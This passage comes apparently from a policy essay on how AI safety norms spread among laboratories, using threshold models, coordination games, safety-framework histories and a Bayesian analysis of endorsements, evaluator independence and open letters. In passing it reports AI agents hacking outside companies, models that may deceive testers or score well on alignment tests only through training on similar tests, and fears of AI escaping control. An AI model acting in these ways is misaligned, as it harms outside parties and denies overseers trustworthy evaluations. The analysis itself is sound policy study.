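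The damage depends on who leaves. If J had gone first, the other nine would have stayed, because none of their decisions depended on J. If E had gone first, F to J would have followed, and A to D would have remained. In this example, losing the most enthusiastic member does the most damage, although promoters naturally worry about the most reluctant one.

This assumes that a laboratory needs as many companions to stay as it needed to join. But a laboratory often has reasons not to leave once it has joined, since critics can quote its old promise and it may already have hired a testing team. Suppose each laboratory will stay with one companion fewer than it needed to join. If A leaves, J will stay with its eight remaining companions, and no other laboratory will leave. Even a modest deterrent to leaving can protect a norm against one defection, though if B left as well, the unravelling would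 begin again.

Real organisations also act unpredictably. Macy and Evtushenko modelled people who occasionally join or leave against their own thresholds, and found that a little randomness made the group's outcome easier to predict. Eventually somebody joins before their threshold is met, which fills the gap that would have stopped everyone else. The effect is much stronger in large groups, so a promoter with only ten laboratories can't rely on it.

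### Experiments on tipping points

Granovetter's model is theoretical, and for decades nobody could test such models properly because researchers can't vary the number of early adopters in a real society. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, varied that number in artificial societies. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer randomly paired the members of a group and showed each pair a picture of a face, which both players named at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a single name.

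The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 percent of the members, and on average only 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new name by the end. In the other five the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the ordinary players switched. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough to change the result from failure to success.

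The experiment does not establish that a quarter of the laboratories can bring over the rest. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 percent to be a universal figure, and in their model it changes with how many past rounds people remember. More importantly, their players wanted only to match each other. No player could gain by using the old name while everybody else used the new one, whereas a laboratory may profit from skipping tests while its rivals carry them out. The confederates also kept going however often they failed to match, which a company that was losing customers might not do. The experiment probably applies best to norms where matching is valuable in itself, such as a common format for reporting test results.

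In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied a situation somewhat closer to that of a company that has to go first. The 1,020 students played in 54 groups, most with 20 members. Players chose blue or green, and at first everyone earned more from blue. Their preferences then switched one by one until everyone would have earned more from green. But a player who failed to match a partner paid a penalty, and the penalty was highest for those who moved early.

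In the model, the tipping point is the share of players that must switch before the rest have reason to follow. It equals 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*, where *b* is the gain from choosing the preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty. If the gain is 40 percent of the penalty, the tipping point is 30 percent. The results fitted the model well. Five of six groups changed when the tipping point was 23 percent, all six changed at 30 percent, and none of six changed at 43 percent. When players could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and five of six groups stayed with a colour that almost everyone had come to dislike.

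The researchers also tested ways to help groups with a tipping point of 43 percent change. A poll in which players could state their preferred colour worked best, and five of six groups changed. A reward for the four players who led the change for longest produced more pioneers, but only three of six groups followed. The researchers attribute this to the reward doing nothing for people slightly less willing to move, like laboratory B among the ten. Most of the pioneers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

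A promoter could copy the poll by privately asking each laboratory how many competitors it would want to adopt first. Laboratories might exaggerate their reluctance to win concessions, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree among themselves. A promoter could also propose a pledge that, as many treaties do, takes effect only when enough parties, say five laboratories, have signed it, so that none has to commit alone.

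### Two kinds of rivalry

By the end of the colour experiment, everyone was better off if everyone switched, and nobody could gain by being the only one to hold out. Whether this is true of rival laboratories depends on what holding out alone is worth. Suppose there are two laboratories, each choosing whether to adopt a testing norm, with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the laboratory in game 1 | Payoff to the laboratory in game 2 |
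|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 3 | 3 |
| It adopts alone | 0 | 0 |
| Neither adopts | 1 | 1 |
| It holds out alone | 4 | 2 |

In game 1, if the rival adopts, the laboratory gets 3 for adopting and 4 for holding out. If the rival holds out, the laboratory gets 0 for adopting and 1 for holding out. Each laboratory does better by holding out, whatever its rival does, so both hold out and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by adopting together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Convincing a laboratory that its rival will adopt doesn't help, because the laboratory would still get 4 for holding out and only 3 for adopting.

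Game 2 differs only in the value of holding out alone, which is now 2, perhaps because some customers refuse to buy untested models. If the laboratory believes its rival will adopt with probability *p*, adopting is worth 3*p* on average and holding out is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Adopting is therefore better when *p* is above 50 percent. At 60 percent, for instance, adopting is worth 1.8 and holding out 1.6. Whether two laboratories both adopt or both refuse depends on whether they trust each other to adopt, even though they want the same outcome.

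The greater a laboratory's reward for holding out while its rival adopts, the more confident it must be that the rival will adopt. If that reward rises to 2.5, the laboratory must think its rival more than two-thirds likely to adopt. At 3 or above, no assurance about the rival gives it a reason to adopt.

A promoter therefore needs to know which game the laboratories are playing. Polls, joint announcements and conditional pledges can solve game 2, because they change what each laboratory expects the other to do. In game 1, somebody has to change the payoffs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) discusses how to do this for a related problem, getting safety researchers to adopt stricter standards of evidence. Conferences could reject papers that don't meet the standards, funders could pay for independent checks, and regulators and public buyers could ask for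 compliance. For a testing norm, public buyers look most promising, because a government that refused to buy untested models would reduce the reward for holding out without having to regulate anyone.

Laboratories tend to return to game 1 when outsiders can't check whether they follow a norm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that companies' danger thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can claim commitments like its competitors' while releasing models on whatever schedule it wants. That company gets the payoff of 4 for holding out, as well as credit for adopting.

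Granovetter preferred thresholds to two-player games because the games treat everyone as alike and make them all decide at once, but the two approaches can be combined. A laboratory with the payoffs of game 1 has no threshold, since it will hold out however many others adopt. Adoption stops at nine laboratories if J has those payoffs, and at one if B does.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are probably the best-documented case of an AI safety norm passing between laboratories. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Magic, a small company that builds coding models, in July 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found that these were still the only four frameworks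 that September.

By then many more companies had promised one. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

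In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in the policy database AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If the company couldn't do so, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company could change its approach later but had to say so publicly and give reasons. The text includes no penalty for breaking these promises. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

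The Seoul announcement solved the problem of the missing second adopter, because all sixteen companies committed together, with the same deadline. But it did little to change what a company could gain by signing and then doing nothing. The joint promise might have been enough if all of them had been playing game 2.

Days before the Paris summit, Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025). By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, all from signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten of the twelve came from the original sixteen signatories.

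The other eight signatories had not done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Every signatory had agreed to publish a framework. Some of these companies might argue that the commitments cover only models as capable as the most advanced ones, and that they have none, but a company without such models could have published a page saying so.

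METR's figure of twelve is the latest full count, but the practice has continued to spread. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, which is not among the twenty signatories, published a risk management policy in early December 2026. Frameworks have also reached companies that build products on the models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users, and found that 15 referred to a safety framework of some kind and 10 had none on record.

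### Did Anthropic start a race to the top?

Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would encourage competitors to introduce similar ones. It calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards. It considers this part of its plan a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies later built similar filters to block requests for help with biological weapons.

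The theory needs more than a good example, because in game 1 a laboratory that sees its rival adopt will hold out and take the 4. For the race to work, the first adoption has to make holding out less attractive, for instance because job applicants, customers and journalists start asking the other laboratories why they have no policy. This could happen, and the order of events is consistent with it. But Google DeepMind took eight months to follow Anthropic. OpenAI took three, which is a short time to write a policy from scratch, so it may have started before Anthropic published. Companies also haven't moved very far towards the top. Under the scoring in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median.

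Shared advisers could explain the early similarities just as well, because two companies that consult the same people may write similar documents without influencing each other. METR proposed the idea before any laboratory adopted it. It publishes example drafts, offers to help laboratories that are considering a policy, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Staff also move between laboratories, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

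The later adoptions match the summit deadlines most closely. Only four frameworks existed in September 2024. A list that METR posted around the time of the Paris summit included five more companies: Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the twelve or so frameworks in 2025. Summits may also have influenced the first adopters, since companies issued statements about their safety policies before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and Google DeepMind's framework appeared in the same month as the Seoul summit. Magic is an exception, because it published its framework seven months before it signed anything.

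Companies may also have been preparing for laws they expected. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This explains the 2026 revisions well but the 2023 policies less well, because California had not yet debated its first bill on the subject in 2023. The companies' policies probably influenced the laws too, since Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped shape them.

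Reputation is the hardest explanation to test, because a company that wants to look responsible might publish at almost any time. Signing a pledge takes little effort. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the pledge was too weak. A year earlier, Mistral was one of the companies without a framework in METR's list.

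More than one of these explanations can be true, and different ones may apply to different companies. Researchers could still separate them to some extent:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the top | Internal records show that a rival acted because of Anthropic's policy, and close competitors adopt before distant ones | Rivals had drafts before September 2023 |
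| Shared staff and advisers | Wording matches METR's drafts, and companies METR worked with adopt sooner than similar ones it didn't | Companies with no such contacts adopt just as early |
| Summit deadlines | Signatories publish just before summits, while similar companies that didn't sign publish nothing | Adoption is steady between summits |
| Expected law | Contents follow the list in a bill, and work stops if the bill fails | Companies outside the law's reach adopt just as readily |
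| Reputation | Companies publish after public criticism or a bad ranking | Companies also make costly changes that outsiders can't see |

Some of this work would be fairly easy. METR's *Published company policies* holds nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026, and a researcher with dated versions from every company could trace where each phrase first appeared. This would not fully separate Anthropic's influence from METR's, because a phrase might have passed from METR to Anthropic and then to everyone else. For that, researchers would need drafts and emails, or interviews with the people who wrote the policies.

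Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, which provides a different kind of rough test. If competitors had mainly been following Anthropic, they should have felt freer to loosen theirs. Instead, the Future of Life Institute found five months later that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fuller frameworks than before. That fits better with the explanation that they were responding to approaching laws. But five months is not long, and a fuller document can still contain weaker promises.

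## Judging whether an endorsement is credible

Few people can judge for themselves whether a rule for AI laboratories would improve safety. Legislators, journalists and company directors mostly rely on endorsements, meaning public support for a norm from people whose judgement or standing they respect. Hesitant laboratories also look at what their rivals, their staff and well-known researchers support. But many of the people who know advanced AI best have worked for a laboratory, own shares in one or have campaigned against one, so listeners have to decide how much to discount what they say.

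### When to believe a biased adviser

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled a decision-maker who takes advice from people with known biases. He found that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. A listener learns a great deal when an adviser who nearly always favours an option recommends against it, and little when that adviser recommends it.

Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins applied similar reasoning to voters in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). They argued that a speaker persuades only if the listener believes the speaker knows something useful and has a reason to be truthful. Shared interests can provide that reason. Where interests differ, a speaker may still be truthful because someone is likely to check the statement, because lying carries a penalty, or because the statement takes effort or money to make. In their laboratory experiments, volunteers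 received advice from another player before predicting coin tosses they couldn't see. The volunteers tended to follow the advice when both players profited from a correct prediction, and to ignore it when the adviser profited from their mistakes. They were more willing to listen when the adviser faced a fine for lying or was likely to be checked.

Sacrificing something to endorse a rule makes the endorsement more credible only if someone who doubted the rule would have refused to do so. A company that spends a million dollars campaigning for a rule that will earn it ten million would profit even if it doubted the rule, so the spending doesn't make its endorsement more credible.

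An endorser's interests affect how much an endorsement should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks a proposed rule is 50 percent likely to improve safety, as if it were drawn at random from 200 rules, 100 of which improve safety. A neutral expert endorses 80 of the rules that improve safety and 20 of those that don't. Since 80 of the 100 endorsed rules improve safety, the endorsement should raise the listener's estimate from 50 to 80 percent.

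Now suppose the endorser is a firm that gains from the rule, perhaps because it already runs the required tests and its competitors don't. It endorses 95 of the good rules and 80 of the bad ones. Only 95 of its 175 endorsements go to good rules, so the listener puts the chance that the rule is good at about 54 percent. A firm that loses from such rules endorses 40 good ones and 5 bad ones. Since 40 of its 45 endorsements go to good rules, the listener puts the chance at about 89 percent.

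In general, if *p* is the listener's initial belief, *g* the chance that the endorser supports a good rule and *b* the chance that it supports a bad one, the new belief is *pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The same reasoning gives the effect of a refusal to endorse:

| Endorser | Supports good rules | Supports bad rules | Belief after endorsement | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
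| Firm that gains | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Firm that loses | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

The firm that gains supports more good rules than the others do, but it also supports most of the bad ones, so its endorsement is very little evidence that a rule is good. Its refusal to endorse a rule counts against the rule as much as the neutral expert's refusal does. Opposition from the firm that loses should worry the listener much less, because that firm opposes most good rules anyway.

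Two people can also hear the same endorsement, reason correctly and still disagree because they started with different estimates of whether the rule will help. A sceptic who thinks the rule is only 10 percent likely to help should move to 31 percent after hearing the neutral expert endorse it, 12 percent after hearing the firm that gains, and 47 percent after hearing the firm that loses.

In practice, listeners also have to guess whether a firm would gain or lose from what it endorses. If they think the two are equally likely, its endorsement should raise their confidence from 50 to about 61 percent. Much of the argument over the laboratories' statements in September 2026 was about whether the laboratories would gain or lose.

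### Four laboratories endorse a slower pace

On Saturday 12 September 2026, after laboratories' AI agents had hacked outside companies, leaders of four American laboratories endorsed slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk agreed an hour later, Sam Altman followed at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

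| Leader | Position | What the company would do without waiting for others |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Laboratories must slow the rate at which models improve | Admit outside evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that laboratories need to pace development | Admit outside evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct but the details need work | Nothing specific |

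News reports often described this as support for a possible pause, but the essay that the other three endorsed asked for less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would instead take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei proposed three steps. First, laboratories would give evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

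Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and that it didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety.

A laboratory that admits evaluators spends some money and gives up some secrecy. Slowing down could hurt it far more, but Amodei left limits on the pace of development to the second step, which depends on other companies. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that is true, the laboratories endorsed a plan that would leave each of them about as competitive as before. That makes the plan easier to adopt, but their support is then weaker evidence that the plan is needed.

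OpenAI made the most visible sacrifice. In an interview released the same day, Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay is expensive for investors who had hoped to sell, but a company can have several reasons to postpone a share sale. Altman gave the interview on the Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared, so the decision was not a response to it.

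Musk gave up nothing by offering his support, which was less of a shock than Berkowitz suggests. He had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in March 2023 and announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Musk later made a more concrete suggestion. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that he wanted leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. Calvert's reasoning supports this idea, because a rival wants to find faults and is therefore convincing when it reports none. A rival's complaints would deserve more suspicion.

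Four endorsements are stronger evidence than one only if the endorsers judged independently. If all four companies stood to gain and each had decided independently, their endorsements would raise the confidence of the listener in the worked example from 50 to about 67 percent. Four independent neutral experts would raise it above 99 percent. But Musk, Altman and Hassabis were all responding to Amodei, and the companies share many commercial interests, so even 67 percent is probably too high.

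### Why critics discounted the endorsements

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Three days later, Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to file for a public share sale, hoping to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Investors could take a warning that a product is dangerously powerful as evidence that it is powerful. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) adds that the companies could present themselves as the market's cautious leaders just when they needed capital. But a company that wanted only a high share price would be unlikely to announce that it should slow down, which weakens this argument. Global markets dipped the following Monday as investors considered the effects of a slowdown.

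The fear of entrenchment is more serious. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei sincere but noted that the proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long term. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, which in the terms of the worked example meant proving they were firms that lose. If they didn't, he said, their warnings were either a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they cover, or election-season manipulation.

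Whether a laboratory gains also depends on what would otherwise happen. In September 2026 members of Congress were demanding action, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A laboratory could be worse off with embedded evaluators than with no rule, but still better off than under a ban.

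Other critics thought the companies had chosen to warn about a convenient danger. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction was drawing attention away from risks that exist today, including the use of AI to kill people in war.

The critics also have interests at stake, so their opposition should be discounted in the same way as the laboratories' support. Venture capitalists may hold stakes in smaller companies that new rules would burden, and American businesses that use cheap Chinese models would suffer if a slowdown led to restrictions on those models.

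### What the laboratories can say in reply

The laboratories' best argument is that a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down while refusing to go first. Employees had made this point two months earlier in the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which described intense pressure on every company not to slow down alone. Sacks's dare doesn't distinguish a sincere company in this position from a cynical one, since both would decline it.

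Anthropic can also point to Amodei's Senate testimony in favour of regulation in July 2023, long before the planned share sale. That testimony answers the suspicion about the share sale better than the suspicion about entrenchment, because Anthropic was already one of the leading companies at the time.

Both companies had also acted by the end of September. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, and Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both had reported slowing some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. These steps followed security failures that the companies had to repair anyway, so the steps are only moderate evidence that the companies are willing to sacrifice speed for safety.

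Finally, outsiders have been able to examine part of the case in Amodei's essay, the claim that AI was speeding up its own development. In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. These estimates support Amodei's description of the problem, but they provide much less evidence about whether embedded evaluators and industry agreements would solve it.

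Together, these replies justify giving the laboratories more than the 54 percent that a firm sure to gain would deserve, but well under the 89 percent for a firm that endorses its own loss. The 61 percent for a listener who can't tell which kind of firm is speaking seems about right as an illustration.

### How independent are the evaluators?

An outside evaluator can make a laboratory's claim more credible by checking it, provided the listener trusts the evaluator. Amodei named METR as an example, and critics immediately questioned its independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) nevertheless introduced METR as "an independent monitoring group", a description that omits the dispute.

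METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny. Its social ties to the industry are closer. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because the standards of independence for accountants would probably disqualify METR, it has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The staffing complaint has some force, as METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the November assessment for eleven weeks.

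*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. It describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. To explain why these ties matter even if everyone is honest, Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. METR's own policy sets a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust" in the result.

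The forum has published minimum conditions for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in them. The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The hardest gap to close is evaluators' need for future access, because disclosure cannot remove the worry that they may not be invited back after a harsh report.

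Some of these ties come with the expertise, because people who understand how a frontier model can deceive its testers often learned it inside a laboratory or beside people who work in one. Someone with no ties to the industry would more easily satisfy Bak-Coleman on independence but might not know enough to notice what matters.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise and independence, and its idea of independence excludes the company's shareholders. But Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic concedes that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, neither of which is yet available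 for this purpose. Accenture has fewer ties to the AI safety movement than METR does but a larger commercial relationship to protect.

A government evaluator would remove the commercial problem but create a political one. A US federal centre tests some companies' models, but it is part of an administration whose president has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax.

Control over publication varies too. For a review in October 2026, Anthropic could veto or edit anything METR wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions. By November, METR had gained the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October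 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers could see METR's main conclusions but could not judge much of the evidence for them.

METR disagreed with Anthropic on one point in the same round of work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid such criticism, so by Calvert's logic the criticism deserves more weight than the reassurance. A shrewd evaluator could include a mild criticism to seem independent, so one disagreement doesn't prove independence, but several serious ones would.

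Even a fully independent evaluator needs reliable methods. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that good scores on alignment tests may only reflect training on similar tests. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI adds that the tests laboratories publish may not reflect how they use their models internally, sometimes with safeguards switched off. Chan had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. The criticism could have damaged those working relationships, which makes it harder to dismiss than the same criticism from a lifelong opponent.

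### Employees who resign and employees who sign

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 and, in a post on X, called for a pause. Someone who resigns in protest gives up a salary and often good relations with former colleagues, and has usually seen things that outsiders haven't, so it is natural to consider them about as credible as a neutral expert, or more so.

Listeners hear about the employee who resigns in protest but not about the thousands who stay. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning if the work is fairly safe, or 3 in 1,000 if it is dangerous. A listener who starts out 50 percent confident that the work is dangerous should move to 75 percent if one particular employee, picked in advance, resigns with a warning. But the chance that at least one of the 2,000 does so is about 86 percent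 even if the work is safe, and nearly 100 percent if it is dangerous. News that at least one person has resigned should therefore move the listener only to about 54 percent, no further than an endorsement from a firm that stands to gain from it. The number of resignations is more informative, and so are specific facts that others can check.

Former insiders also disagree with one another. Coxon wanted a pause because AI systems might escape control, while Shoker thought such fears distracted from present harms.

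Employees can also speak out without resigning. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research. The signers have the same inside knowledge as someone who resigns, but most risked less. Signing carried little risk at Anthropic, where Amodei signed too. The request was also modest, since a person can support developing the means to slow research without wanting to slow it now.

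The number of signatures may also matter because it shows readers, even those who learn nothing new about the danger, that many people at rival companies would accept a joint slowdown. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. The poll in Andreoni and colleagues' colour experiment worked in the same way.

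### Expert open letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, as well as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely.

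The one-sentence statement was persuasive because academics without a product to sell agreed with executives who might have been expected to play down the danger. But it endorsed no rule, so citing it in favour of a testing norm or a pause overstates what the signatories agreed to. It also didn't commit the executives to anything, and they went on building larger models.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 asks for much more, because it calls for a prohibition. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were not among the signatories at its launch. Their absence is unsurprising, since the statement moves from raising a concern to proposing a policy that would end their companies' main project. It isn't strong evidence against the prohibition, because a firm that would lose from it would usually refuse to sign even if it were wise. Many other signatories,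 including religious and royal figures, have no special knowledge of AI, so any influence they have doesn't come from expertise.

Open letters have the same weakness as resignations, because they don't show who declined to take part. Surveying the whole field helps correct for this. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Most people invited to take part didn't answer, and those with strong views may have been more likely to. Still, the result suggests that many researchers shared the concerns of the 2023 signatories, though the field had no consensus.

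### Whom the public trusts

Olson's article carries the headline "no one trusts AI companies", but its evidence comes mostly from investors and officials. Broader evidence comes from a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, in which about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and a similar share doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts surveyed shared each doubt.

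Low trust in a company doesn't show how people respond when it argues for restrictions on itself. They might dismiss the endorsement along with everything else the company says, or believe it as they would a confession. An experiment could separate these reactions by showing people the same proposed rule with an endorsement randomly attributed to a laboratory, a university researcher, a former employee or an evaluator. It should also vary whether readers learn of the endorser's financial interest, since Calvert's reasoning applies only to listeners who know about the endorser's bias.

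### Questions to ask of any endorsement

- What exactly does the endorser support? It may be the existence of a danger, a general direction, or a rule that somebody could break.
- What has the endorser seen that the listener hasn't, and does it bear on this rule or only on AI in general?
- Would the endorser gain or lose compared with what is otherwise likely to happen, which may be a stricter law?
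- How likely is it that the endorser would have said the same thing about a useless rule?
- What has the endorser already given up, and would someone who doubted the rule have given it up too?
- Who can check the claim, who chose and pays them, and who can edit their report?
- How many people had the chance to endorse, how many did, and did they decide separately?

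## Borrowing moral authority from religious leaders, monarchs and scientific institutions

Pope Leo XIV and King Charles III both took up the subject of AI in 2026, although neither has expertise in testing models. Their support for a safety rule is therefore very little evidence that the rule would work. People promoting a norm look for such sponsors anyway, because a respected sponsor can help it spread whether or not anyone judges its merits.

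### What a moral sponsor adds

The most obvious benefit is attention. In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) that called for urgent action on climate change. An AP-NORC poll about a month later found that roughly 40 percent of American Catholics had heard of it. Few scientific reports reach anywhere near that many people.

A religious leader can also turn a technical question into a moral one. A pope can argue that a company has no right to expose strangers to a danger they never accepted. People can form a view on that even if they couldn't follow an engineer's estimate of how often a test misses a dangerous ability in an AI model.

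Rivals who would stay away from each other's events may accept an invitation from a host who sells no AI. Governments have used the Vatican in this way. Argentina and Chile came close to war over islands in the Beagle Channel in 1978, then accepted papal mediation and signed a treaty in 1984. In ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI says the King can gather AI companies because Buckingham Palace has cachet and Britain is outside the contest between the United States and China.

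A company finds it harder to refuse a pope or a king than to ignore a campaigner's letter. But shame works only if outsiders know which companies the sponsor asked and which ones refused.

A scientific academy has expertise as well as standing, so it can back a much more specific rule. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier.

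The academy had advantages that a pope or king lacks when addressing AI companies. It spoke to its own profession, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. Those conditions didn't bind privately funded companies, and today private companies build nearly all the most advanced AI models.

### Evidence from climate change and an American election

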